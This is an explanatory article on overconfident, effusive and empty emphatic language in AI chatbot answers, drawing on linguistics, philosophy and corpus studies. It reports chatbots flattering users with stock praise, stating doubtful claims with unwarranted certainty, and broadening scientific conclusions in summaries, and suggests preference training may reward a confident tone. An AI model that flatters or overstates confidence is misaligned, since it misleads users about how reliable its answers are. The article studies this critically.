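# Overconfident and effusive language in AI answers: emphasis without reasons, and how users respond to it

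## What does it mean to signal importance without substance?

Overconfident and effusive language expresses more certainty, weight or warmth than the content supports. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often write this way. They might state a doubtful date as settled fact, call a routine tip "absolutely crucial", or answer an ordinary question with "What a brilliant question!" People also write like this, for example in advertising copy and job references. Researchers have studied chatbots specifically, partly because one system writes for millions of readers, and partly because readers who cannot check an answer have little besides its wording to judge it by.

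### Confidence, importance and enthusiasm

An answer can overstate how likely a claim is to be true (confidence), how much the claim matters (importance), or how good the user's question or work is (enthusiasm). These tend to occur together in conversation, since someone who is sure that a thing matters usually sounds enthusiastic too, but each can easily occur without the others. "Your keyboard definitely has a space bar" expresses confidence about a trivial fact. "This mole might be a melanoma" is tentative, but the possibility is very important to the reader. "What a brilliant question!" expresses enthusiasm without making any claim about the subject.

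Each kind of overstatement also takes different evidence to detect. Detecting overconfidence requires checking how often statements made in that tone turn out to be true. An importance claim, a statement that something matters, is unsupported when the text gives no reason and names no consequence, which a reader can check from the text alone. Praise has to be compared with the work itself, because a compliment that a weak essay and a strong one both receive doesn't reflect the quality of either. An experiment on one of these therefore settles little about the others. For example, people might trust a confident answer more and still find flattery off-putting.

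Linguists had separated confidence from importance well before chatbots existed. In *Stance and engagement*, Hyland (2005) studied how writers show where they stand in 240 research articles from eight disciplines, about 1.4 million words. He put words of doubt and words of certainty in two separate classes. He classed expressions of importance as "attitude markers", which express the writer's feeling about a claim (surprise, agreement, frustration, importance) rather than commitment to its truth. He classed "It is important to note" as a directive, because it steers the reader's attention. None of the nine features in his scheme covers praise for the reader, which research articles have little reason to include. Effusive replies resemble the language of service work more than that of scholarship, so research on academic writing is less help in understanding them.

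### Hedges, certainty markers and the two meanings of "booster"

A hedge, such as "may", "perhaps" or "I think", lowers commitment to a claim. A certainty marker, such as "clearly", "definitely" or "obviously", raises it. An amplifier strengthens the word it modifies, as in "deeply grateful" or "completely empty". A sentence can combine these. "The effect may be extremely large" contains a hedge and an amplifier, and a reader who notices only "extremely large" will miss that the claim is uncertain.

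Two research traditions use the word "booster" for different things. Hyland uses it for certainty markers. Randolph Quirk and his co-authors, whose *Comprehensive Grammar of the English Language* (1985) is a standard reference, use it for one of two kinds of amplifier, the other being the maximizer. hellog's *intensifier の分類* (2020), a post on a Japanese blog about the history of English, reproduces Quirk's word lists.

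| Term | What the word does | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedge (Hyland) | Lowers commitment to a claim | possible, might, perhaps |
| Booster (Hyland), i.e. certainty marker | Raises commitment to a claim | clearly, obviously, demonstrate |
| Booster (Quirk) | Marks a high degree | deeply, greatly, highly |
| Maximizer (Quirk) | Marks the top of the scale | absolutely, completely, utterly |

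Recent work on AI uses both Hyland's and Quirk's senses of "booster". *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) gives "proven" as a booster, which fits Hyland's sense. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) takes its hedges from Hyland but its boosters and maximizers from Quirk, so its results about "boosters" concern words like "deeply" and "heartily" and don't directly apply to "clearly". *boostering your introduction and conclusion* (2016), a guide to academic prose, lists both "clearly" and "the importance of" as boosters because both add force. That is reasonable writing advice, but a count based on such a list could not distinguish a rise in certainty from a rise in importance claims.

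Certainty markers do not simply cancel hedges. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested AI systems that review research papers. It started from confident and cautious rewrites of the same papers, then changed only the hedges or only the boosters (Hyland's term for certainty markers). Adding hedges to the confident version lowered the scores from all three reviewer models. Adding boosters to the cautious version also lowered the scores, though it should have raised them if boosters simply cancelled hedges. Removing boosters from the confident version made a significant difference for only one model.

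Most studies in this area count words from a list, which is quick but ignores how each word is used. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, counted hedges and boosters in 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, and warn that their method counts hedges in quotations the same way as hedges in the authors' own voice. Hyland had his cases examined for function, which is slower. A list also can't reliably classify words whose function depends on context. According to hellog, "quite" is a maximizer in "quite empty" but a moderate downgrade in "quite good". The lists also differ, with Quirk's classing "extremely" as a maximizer and *Intensifying Adverbs in English and Romanian* (2015) classing it as a booster.

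*Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) summarises earlier research on how intensifiers lose their original meaning, come to mark only degree, and then give way to newer ones. The "terribly" in "terribly sad", for example, no longer suggests terror, only degree. Emphatic words therefore weaken with use even among people, before chatbots add to that use.

Certainty markers are not a fault in themselves. In Hyland's corpus they appeared 5.8 times per 1,000 words, against 14.5 for hedges and 6.4 for attitude markers, and their rate ranged from 3.2 in electrical engineering to 9.7 in philosophy. The human writers were not always candid either. A sociologist told Hyland that "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say". The right amount of emphasis depends on the field and the occasion, so showing that a text overstates requires checking whether it gives reasons for its emphasis,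 as well as counting words.

### A test for substance

Emphatic words signal importance without substance if deleting them, along with any sentence that consists of nothing else, would not lose the reader a reason, a consequence, a comparison or a quantity.

> Backups are absolutely crucial. It is vitally important to take them seriously, and everyone who uses a computer should make them a top priority.

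After the deletion, what remains is roughly "everyone who uses a computer should make backups". The reader has lost nothing that would help with a decision. Someone who already doubted whether backups were worth the bother has no more to go on than before. Compare a second version:

> When your drive fails, you lose everything you have saved since your last backup. If one drive in fifty fails each year, you have about a one-in-ten chance of losing files this way over five years. You will lose at most a day's work if you plug in an external drive and switch on automatic daily backups. A second copy online protects your files in case of fire or theft.

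This version has no emphatic words to delete. It names the loss, gives a figure for how often it happens, suggests a remedy, and compares the outcome with and without that remedy. (The one-in-fifty rate is made up for the example. The five-year figure follows from it, since 1 − 0.98⁵ is about 0.096.) Unlike the first version, it also gives readers something they can dispute, by looking up real failure rates or noticing that all the files are already in an online folder.

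An answer can include a reason even for users who want short answers, although the second answer here is longer than the first. "Back up every day, because a failed drive loses everything saved since the last copy" is fifteen words long, compared with twenty-four for the empty version.

The test detects missing support, not falsehood, so a false reason or a fabricated number will pass it. It also works better on a whole answer than on a single sentence. If one step in a list of ten is marked "important", the reader learns which step to do first. If all ten are marked, that comparison is lost, even though the sentence describing the first marked step hasn't changed. Certainty markers can't be judged from a single sentence either. Deleting "clearly" from "the treaty clearly dates from 1648" removes a signal about reliability, and the value of that signal depends on how often the same system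 is wrong when it writes "clearly". Praise like "Great essay!" can be deleted without loss, whereas "your second paragraph answers the objection that most essays on this topic skip" gives the essay's author a reason and a comparison to use.

Emphasis is sometimes justified. Sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, can cause a fatal drop in blood pressure when combined with nitroglycerin, which people take for chest pain. An answer that opens with "Never take these together" and then gives that reason uses emphasis properly. Without the word "never", the answer would still state the consequence, so its claim of importance has support. The emphatic wording helps someone who is skimming notice a warning that could be fatal to miss. The certainty is also justified, because the interaction is well established. But importance and certainty need to be judged separately. If the only evidence that a herbal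 remedy causes severe bleeding is a few case reports, an answer should still stress the warning but express less confidence. It should say that the evidence is thin but the harm would be grave, and recommend asking a pharmacist before taking the remedy.

### What is wrong with empty emphasis

Wasted words are a small harm. Two philosophers help to say why the larger one arises.

Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) describes conversation as a cooperative activity and sets out maxims that speakers normally follow and listeners assume they follow. The maxims of quantity ask a speaker to be as informative as the exchange requires and no more so. The maxims of quality, as worded in the summary *Grice's System*, forbid saying what one believes to be false and add, "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." Calling something important without giving a reason breaks both quantity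 maxims, because it uses too many words to give too little information. Stating a doubtful answer confidently breaks the evidence maxim, even if the answer turns out to be right.

The maxims can conflict. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a speaker who must either tell the listener less than they want or assert something without enough evidence. A chatbot faces the same choice when a user asks for the year of an obscure battle. The usual solution is to hedge. "Probably in the 1640s, though I am not sure of the year" gives the information available and indicates how reliable it is. On this view, a hedge is part of the information, so a system that drops its hedges to sound more helpful makes its answer less informative.

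Grice also explains how a phrase with hardly any content can mislead. Listeners infer more than the words state, and he called what they infer an implicature. Someone who reads "this setting is absolutely crucial" assumes that the writer is cooperative and would not single out the setting without reasons, so they conclude that the writer has reasons and left them out for brevity. If there were none, the reader now believes something false that the answer never stated. It is doubtful whether a chatbot has intentions of the kind Grice had in mind, but readers make the inference anyway, at least until they learn that the same phrase turns up everywhere.

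Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes liars, who keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, quotes Frankfurt's definition of the essence of bullshit, "this indifference to how things really are". Bullshit can therefore be true. The New Republic's *ON BULLSHIT* gives the example of a president's true statement, which he would have made even if it had been false.

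Anyone can test that counterfactual by asking a chatbot about backups, stretching before a run and the choice of font for a CV. If all three answers contain "crucial", the word does not depend on the subject. Researchers have since built measurements on Frankfurt's idea, including a division of "machine bullshit" into four types, but it is debatable how much of his account applies to chatbots. The New Republic argues that the bullshitter is a kind of liar, because he has to hide his indifference, and hiding takes an intention that a chatbot may lack. This objection may undermine the accusation of bad faith, but it does not affect the claim that a chatbot's wording fails to track the facts.

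Humbug, a notion the philosopher Max Black defined shortly before Frankfurt wrote, fits empty praise better. Prospect gives Black's definition as deceptive misrepresentation, short of lying, of "somebody's own thoughts, feeling, or attitudes". "What a brilliant question!" presents an admiring judgement without misstating anything about the world. If an AI responds to every question with the same line, nobody made that judgement.

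### How developers make a chatbot

The first stage of building a chatbot is training a large language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, using an enormous body of books, web pages and code, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. After "Backups are absolutely", words like "essential" will probably rank high because people often write that, and any reason they went on to give would appear in later tokens.

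A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. So developers collect example questions with good answers, written by people or by another model, and continue the same kind of training on them. The model learns the format of an answer and the tone of the examples.

Then comes preference training, which tunes the model towards the answers that raters like better. Raters, who may be people or other AI systems, compare two answers to the same question and choose one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. A common formula links the scores to the choices:

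P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred, and if A scores one point higher, it is preferred about 73% of the time. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the wording that scored well more likely. When the preferences come from human raters, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some methods train directly on the pairs without a separate reward model. Many developers also add a round of training on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming.

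In the basic form of this procedure, the system records only whether the rater chose A or B. A rater who picked A for its correct figure and one who picked it for its friendly opening leave the same record. The reward model learns from many pairs what winning answers have in common, so it can give higher scores for any feature that tends to accompany winning, including a confident tone.

### Calibration, trust and reliance

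Verbal confidence is how sure an answer sounds, whether through words ("certainly", "I believe") or a stated percentage. A model is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the stated percentage matches the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model attaches "90% sure" to 200 answers. If 180 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 140 are right, or 70%, it is overconfident by 20 points. The expected calibration error is an average of such gaps over all levels. A calibrated model is not necessarily accurate. One that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and reports 50% each time is perfectly calibrated, because half its guesses are right on average, but its answers are useless.

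A user's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is acting on an answer, and a user can do one without the other. A traveller may distrust a chatbot's timetable and still run for the train it listed, because there is no time to check. Overreliance is acting on answers that are wrong. The opposite error, ignoring answers that are right, is usually harder to notice because the user seldom learns that the answer was right.

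A user can trust a chatbot the right amount overall and still misjudge many individual answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and a user who knows this accepts 80 of its answers at random. On average, the user will accept 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones. To do better, the user needs some sign of which answers to doubt. The wording could be that sign only if certainty markers appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

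## How much do models exaggerate, compared with human writers?

Wikipedia's volunteer editors read a lot of chatbot prose because people paste it into articles. One group of them, WikiProject AI Cleanup, keeps a guide to recognising it called *Signs of AI writing*. One entry covers "undue emphasis on significance", meaning sentences that tie an ordinary detail to something larger. Phrases to watch for include "a pivotal role", "setting the stage for" and "underscores its importance".

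A 2024 revision of the article on the Statistical Institute of Catalonia, for example, called its founding in 1989 "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". It also named a consequence, a statistical system suited to Catalonia's "unique socio-economic context", but one could write that about any regional statistics office. In the article on Bacnotan, a town in the Philippines, someone added that the Spanish had altered the spelling of its name, and that this "highlights the enduring legacy of the community's resistance". Some passages describe a subject as minor and still inflate its importance. A draft about an early aircraft engine says that it "saw only limited application" and in the same sentence places it in "the broader history of early aviation engineering".

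The editors attribute the habit to models' preference for statistically likely wording. Writers on the web usually describe famous people in positive, important-sounding terms, while the specific facts about any one person are rare. So a model might turn "inventor of the first train-coupling device" into "a revolutionary titan of industry", which makes the subject "simultaneously less specific and more exaggerated". If this is right, the same preference produces both the emphasis and the lack of substance, because the grand phrase replaces the fact that could have justified it.

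The guide is advice from Wikipedia editors and gives no rate at which chatbots or people write this way. The wider Wikipedia community has not reviewed it, and the editors warn that editorials, blogs and fan fiction share many of the signs. What it says about inflated significance may also be out of date. The editors' October 2026 list of the most common signs in new AI text includes Markdown formatting, vague statements of connection and stock emphasis on media coverage, but not inflated significance. Newer chatbots may exaggerate less, or their users may have learned to delete the giveaway phrases.

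### Hype in science before chatbots

To say that models exaggerate more than people, we need to know how often people exaggerate. Scientific abstracts are a good source for this because there are millions of them and they are dated. They also show that human writers were becoming more promotional long before ChatGPT.

Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, describe two large earlier studies. One found that positive words became more common relative to neutral and negative ones between 1974 and 2014 in 25 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The other found that the use of 139 promotional adjectives grew significantly from 1985 to 2020 in about 2.4 million abstracts of work funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Cunningham and colleagues counted 139 promotional words, such as "novel", "robust" and "innovative",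 in 17 million abstracts from 2000 to 2024. The rate rose steadily in all 23 fields they examined, and faster from 2023.

Machine learning has its own version of the trend. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that sensational words in abstracts at NeurIPS, the field's flagship conference, went from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024. Preprints outside machine learning rose more slowly. The last two of those years fall after ChatGPT's release, so human writers can't take the blame for the whole increase. (The paper is also an argument for stricter writing rules, though the counts don't depend on the argument.)

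The acceleration in hype since 2023 suggests that chatbots added to it. Cunningham and colleagues scored each abstract for 300 words that are unusually common in AI-written abstracts, and found that hype rose along with this AI score. Some of this relationship may exist because the two measures share words. "Groundbreaking" is among the ten words most typical of AI in their data and is also a standard entry in lists of hype words, so a single use could raise both scores.

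### Emphatic words since ChatGPT

Hype was already growing before chatbots, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate their effect. Researchers who study "excess vocabulary" avoid this by comparing a word's frequency with the frequency predicted from earlier years. Boggia (2026) reports in *Artificial Epanorthosis* that Dmitry Kobak and colleagues did this for more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that at least 13.5% of those published in 2024 had gone through a language model, with around 40% in some subgroups. The figure is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without leaving any telltale words in it. It doesn't measure exaggeration, because some telltale words, such as "delve", are neutral.

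Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, come closer to the question. They counted emphatic words, certainty markers and hedges in 638,937 preprint abstracts running to April 2026. Three groups of abstracts, in AI, quantitative biology and statistics, came from the preprint server arXiv, and a fourth came from its medical counterpart medRxiv. For each word, they fitted a line to the monthly rate, with a possible break in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT:

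rate in month t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I + β₃T + error

I is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 from then on, and T counts the months since the release. β₁ is the word's slope before the release, β₂ is any sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards. A word that rose sharply in 2023 and then fell back could have a β₃ near zero. To catch such words, they also extended the old trend through 2023 and 2024 and averaged the gap between the trend and the actual rate. The table gives some of these gaps, in standard deviations of the word's monthly rate before the release.

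| Gap from the old trend, 2023–24 | AI | Quantitative biology | Statistics | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "crucial" | 3.39 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 3.84 |
| "pivotal" | 6.87 | 3.12 | 2.03 | 0.54 |
| "underscore" | 19.16 | 7.05 | 11.27 | 7.67 |
| Certainty markers | 3.43 | 2.46 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| Hedges | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.94 | −0.89 | 0.91 |

"Crucial" and "pivotal" ran above trend in every group, as did "underscore", the verb that Wikipedia's editors single out. The increases are measured in standard deviations. A word that was rare and steady before 2022 had a tiny standard deviation, so a few extra uses per thousand abstracts produce a very large score. The 6.87 for "pivotal" therefore doesn't mean that authors added it more often than "crucial".

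Neither adjective shows a significant lasting change in slope in any group, which fits a surge that then levelled off or receded. The slope for "crucially" turned upwards in all four groups, although its gap in 2023–24 was small and not significant. Authors, or newer models, may have dropped the adjectives that had become notorious while use of the less conspicuous "crucially" kept growing. The data can't show whether this happened, and "importantly" doesn't fit the explanation well, because its slope turned downwards in AI and statistics and upwards only in medicine.

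The results for confidence are more mixed than those for importance. The slope for hedges turned down in the three arXiv groups and up in medicine. The slope for certainty markers turned up significantly only in statistics and medicine. Hubarava and Ineichen conclude that there was no "universal shift toward greater assertiveness". This seems right for medicine, where authors used more certainty markers and more hedges. The arXiv abstracts do seem to have become somewhat more assertive, since certainty markers ran above trend in all three groups while the slope for hedges fell.

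None of this shows that chatbots caused the changes, as the two researchers stress. They reran the analysis with false release dates between 2018 and 2021 and often found changes in the same direction, so some of the drift began before the true release date. The true date gave the largest change in 19 of 20 checks, which makes a coincidence less likely. Averaging over all abstracts also dilutes any effect of AI assistance. If a model helped write only 13.5% of them, the average would move by only 13.5% of the difference between AI-assisted and unassisted prose, so a small overall change could come from a large difference. Measuring that difference requires comparing model and human texts directly.

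### "Not a course, but a journey"

Boggia compared models with human writers on their use of one emphatic construction, epanorthosis, in which the writer rejects a term to replace it with a stronger one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The second sentence makes the course sound very important but gives no information about what a student would learn.

He asked three Claude models of different sizes (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) for short texts in several genres, using prompts that didn't mention rhetoric. He split these texts and a set of human-written texts into windows of a few hundred words, and counted three forms of the construction: "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence "Not X. Y." The table gives rates per 10,000 words, with the number of windows in brackets. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the labels "human"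 and "model" made no difference.

| Genre | Human writers | Claude models | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oratory | 14.9 (19) | 33.5 (17) | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essay | 17.2 (71) | 22.0 (18) | 0.37 |
| Academic abstract | 3.6 (47) | 7.8 (18) | 0.28 |
| Narrative fiction | 7.5 (84) | 4.1 (18) | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 (75) | 1.3 (21) | 0.05 |
| Journalism | 2.4 (128) | 2.0 (28) | 0.89 |
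| Encyclopedia | 1.2 (21) | 1.4 (18) | 1.00 |

The models used the construction about twice as often as human speakers in oratory, but only about a sixth as often as human writers in informal answers. The higher rate in oratory comes from the two larger models, Sonnet (37) and Opus (46), while Haiku's rate (15) matches the human one. Boggia interprets this as a failure to suit the register, since the models overuse the construction when addressing an audience and underuse it among peers.

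The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. If a window averages 300 words, the oratory result comes from about 17 constructions in the model texts and 8 or 9 in the human ones, and the models' informal answers contained about one. Boggia also ran seven tests without adjusting for their number, and says that neither result would remain significant after a strict adjustment. (Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by seven gives about 0.007.) The human orators include Jefferson, Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt, so the comparison is partly between writing from different centuries. All three models come from one company, so the result may not hold for chatbots in general.

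The detector may also be less accurate on human text than on model text, which would make the models' overuse in oratory look too small and their underuse in informal answers look too large. Two annotators checked an Italian version against 206 hand-labelled windows. Its flags were correct 82% of the time in model text but only 17% of the time in human text, because people mostly use "not" and "but" for ordinary contrasts. Nobody has checked the English version this way. If the same error rates applied, the true rates in oratory would be roughly 27 for the models and 2.5 for the humans, a gap of about eleven times instead of two. In informal answers they would be about 1.1 and 1.4, and the underuse would almost disappear. This calculation ignores constructions the detector missed, and it applies to English an Italian result based on only 26 model windows. Still, it suggests that the overuse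 finding is more reliable than the underuse finding.

Boggia tested several ways to reduce the construction in Italian text. With a plain prompt, the Claude models used it 39.6 times per 10,000 words in oratory and 56.9 times in argument, compared with human rates of about 14 and 12. When the prompt included one more line telling them to write affirmatively, the rates fell to 10.9 and 17.2. The rate in promotional text fell from 32.3 to 16.8, but there were so few texts that this could be chance. Generating six versions and keeping the one with the fewest instances cut the overall rate by about two-thirds, and rewriting the draft in a second pass removed the construction entirely.

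He also retrained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training it on 797 plainly worded answers cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7, well below the human level. An earlier attempt, which trained the model to prefer the plain version in pairs of answers, had raised the rate from 60.3 to 68.9. The retraining was an add-on that could run at partial strength, and at three-quarters strength the rate in argument was 12.3, close to the human rate of 12. He didn't measure whether the plainer texts kept their meaning, which matters because some corrections are legitimate. For example, "The meeting is not on Tuesday but on Wednesday" uses the same construction to give the reader information.

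### Polishing other people's essays

Chatbots also edit text that people have already written, so an editing model could add emphasis to a human draft. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *The Cost of Perfect English*, tested this with 106 argumentative essays by Chinese university students writing in English. They asked four models to polish each essay to the standard of "elite American/British academic discourse" without adding arguments, then counted hedges and certainty markers per 1,000 words. (They use "booster" in Hyland's sense.)

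| Version | Hedges | Certainty markers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students' originals | 7.97 | 9.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.68 | 8.59 |
| GPT-4o | 7.88 | 7.21 |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 6.50 | 7.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 3.98 | 4.91 |

All four models lowered the average rate of certainty markers, such as "undoubtedly", in the essays. Hedges rose slightly with DeepSeek, stayed level with GPT-4o, fell somewhat with Qwen and halved with Gemini. Gemini came closest to shifting the essays towards confidence, since it cut hedges slightly more steeply than certainty markers, but the balance between the two barely changed.

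These are averages without significance tests, and the essays varied widely. The standard deviation for hedges in the originals was 8.62, larger than the mean. The students also used more certainty markers than hedges, whereas Hyland's published articles had two and a half hedges for every certainty marker. The instruction to aim for academic prose therefore favored cutting certainty, and the same models might add certainty to a draft that began cautiously. The clearest change was in words like "we" and "you", which fell from 17.16 per 1,000 words to between 1.92 and 4.55, so the essays became less conversational without becoming more emphatic.

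### Conclusions broader than the evidence

A text can overstate a finding without any emphatic words. If a trial finds that a drug "lowered blood pressure in 200 men over 60", summarizing this as "the drug lowers blood pressure" extends the claim to women, younger people and future patients.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries from ten models for three changes of this kind: from a claim about specific or counted people to an unquantified one about a whole group, such as "children like sweets"; from past to present tense; and from a description to a recommendation. They called a conclusion "generalized" if it had any of the three resulting features.

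One trial in the sample tested dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on particular treatments or none. The drug controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks at two stated doses. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this as the drug being "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. A doctor who read only the summary would not learn the doses, the duration or the comparison with placebo.

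The comparison with human writers used 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same articles. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The models' summaries generalised much more often than the experts' (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

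An odds ratio of 4.85 means that the odds of generalising were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the human ones, not that the models generalised five times as often. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. If, hypothetically, 30% of the human summaries generalised, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 2.08, which corresponds to about 68% of the models' summaries, a little over twice as many. The 4.85 is also a pooled figure, and the ratio varies widely between models. Converting the regression coefficients that Peters and Chin-Yee report gives odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

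The models varied just as widely in a second test, where they summarised abstracts. The table shows how many of the summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Source | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
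| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common in every model tested with and without that request, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the summaries of abstracts, it roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0, which makes the wording less random, cut the odds by 76%.

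Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and they recommend Claude for summaries. But by their own counts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 of the 100 medical conclusions and narrowed 2, a split that would almost never happen by chance if broadening and narrowing were equally likely. It was still far closer to the originals than LLaMA 3.3 70B, which broadened 71.

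Some features of the study probably make the models look worse than they would in everyday comparisons. The human summarisers were specialists writing for other doctors, and a university press office would likely generalise more than they did. The criteria are also strict, because the researchers compared each summary with its source and did not check whether the broader claim was true. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" therefore counts as a generalisation even if the finding holds generally. That is a fair standard for a summary, since the user asked for what the source concluded, but the count includes many shifts in tense that would mislead few readers. The models date from early 2025 or before, and models from the same period differed so much that the figures are a poor guide to their successors.

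This is still the strongest evidence that some chatbots overstate more than people do, because models and experts summarised the same articles and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence is about how broad the claims are, which is closer to confidence than to importance or enthusiasm.

### What word lists cannot show

Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the overgeneralised summaries contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". A tool that counts hedges would rate such a summary as cautious even though its conclusion covers far more people than the study did.

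Word lists also overcount empty emphasis, because they include emphasis that has a reason behind it. "Hydration is crucial" and "hydration is crucial because this drug can damage dry kidneys" each add one to the count for "crucial". The rise of "crucial" in abstracts could therefore come from more empty claims, or from authors explaining more often why their problem matters. Similarly, Liu and Zhu count "must" as a certainty marker, but half of their essays argue about a smoking ban, where "restaurants must ban smoking" expresses an obligation.

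*Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) measured how often adjectives of novelty are used as hype in human-written NIH grant abstracts. Three annotators judged 50 sentences for each of 11 adjectives. One of their criteria closely resembles the deletion test for empty emphasis. Under it, an adjective is hype if removing it would leave the content of the sentence unchanged, but not if the sentence justifies it, as in "the study is innovative because no previous research..."

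After discussion, the annotators judged 392 of 537 uses to be hype. The share was 82% for "innovative" and 68% for "unique", but only 36% for "novel" and 34% for "first", which often appears in phrases like "first weeks of therapy". Counting every "novel" as hype would be wrong nearly two times out of three, at least in grant abstracts, and "novel" is one of the words Cunningham and colleagues count. The upward trend they report could still be real, since a constant error rate would inflate every year equally, but the level of hype in any one year is less certain.

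"Groundbreaking", "revolutionary", "unparalleled" and "unprecedented" were counted as hyperbole 100% of the time, largely because the guidelines classify them that way whether or not their use is justified. One annotator kept looking for justified uses and stopped only after discussion. Batalo and colleagues point out that penicillin really was revolutionary, so a rule like this will sometimes count a true description as hyperbole.

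People don't always agree on whether a text gives reasons for its emphasis. The three annotators initially disagreed on 119 of the 550 sentences, even though they had a guideline and only one adjective to judge in each. To compare how often models and people use emphasis without reasons, researchers would have to have annotators judge model and human text in the same genre without knowing which was which. The annotators would also have to read past the end of each sentence, because writers often give the reason in the next one.

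## Where does the habit come from?

A chatbot's empty emphasis could come from the text it learned from, the way it writes, or training on people's preferences. More than one of these may contribute, but researchers can partly separate them because each should make the emphasis appear in different places.

The web is full of advertising, press releases and fundraising appeals, and even scientific abstracts had been growing more promotional for decades before ChatGPT. A model that learns to predict such text will learn to produce it. If this were the whole explanation, a model would use words like "crucial" about as often as its training text does, and a base model, which has had only this first stage of training, would already have the habit in full.

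The second explanation is that a chatbot writes one token at a time and, in the basic setup, can't revise what it has written. A person who writes "It is crucial to note that" and then finds nothing worth noting can delete the phrase, but a model has to continue from it. Stock phrases such as "plays a crucial role" are also safer continuations than specific reasons because they fit almost any subject. If this were the main cause, the habit would be about equally strong in every model that writes this way, and would weaken when a model could plan or revise.

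Preference training could produce the habit if raters tend to pick emphatic answers. If this is the cause, the finished chatbot should use more emphasis than its base model, and raters should favour the more emphatic of two answers that are otherwise the same.

### Looking for the source of "delve"

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tried to separate such causes for words that ChatGPT overuses. They first compared word frequencies in biomedical abstracts from 2020 and 2024, and set aside words that had spiked for an obvious reason, such as "omicron". This left 50 words whose rise was unexplained. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals. Among these, "delves" had risen in published abstracts from 0.21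 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, and "underscores" from 4.5 to 45.2. Many of the 21, including "delve", carry no emphasis, so the results concern overused words in general.

To test the first explanation, Juzek and Ward looked for the words in the kinds of text that models probably learn from. ChatGPT's abstracts used them far more often than arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia or a large collection made up mostly of news. Juzek and Ward also checked a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria, and found no regional variety of English in which the words were especially common. This second check is weak because most of the regional collections contain only about a million words. Biomedical authors in 2020 used "delve" about 0.6 times per million words, so if a regional variety used it three times as often, we would expect only about two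 examples in a collection of that size.

The comparison with news and Wikipedia is better evidence that ChatGPT doesn't simply reproduce the frequencies in its training text. It is weaker evidence about promotional text, because none of these collections consists of brochures or sales pages. Juzek and Ward also had no access to ChatGPT's training data, and they suspect that the data has some influence despite their negative result.

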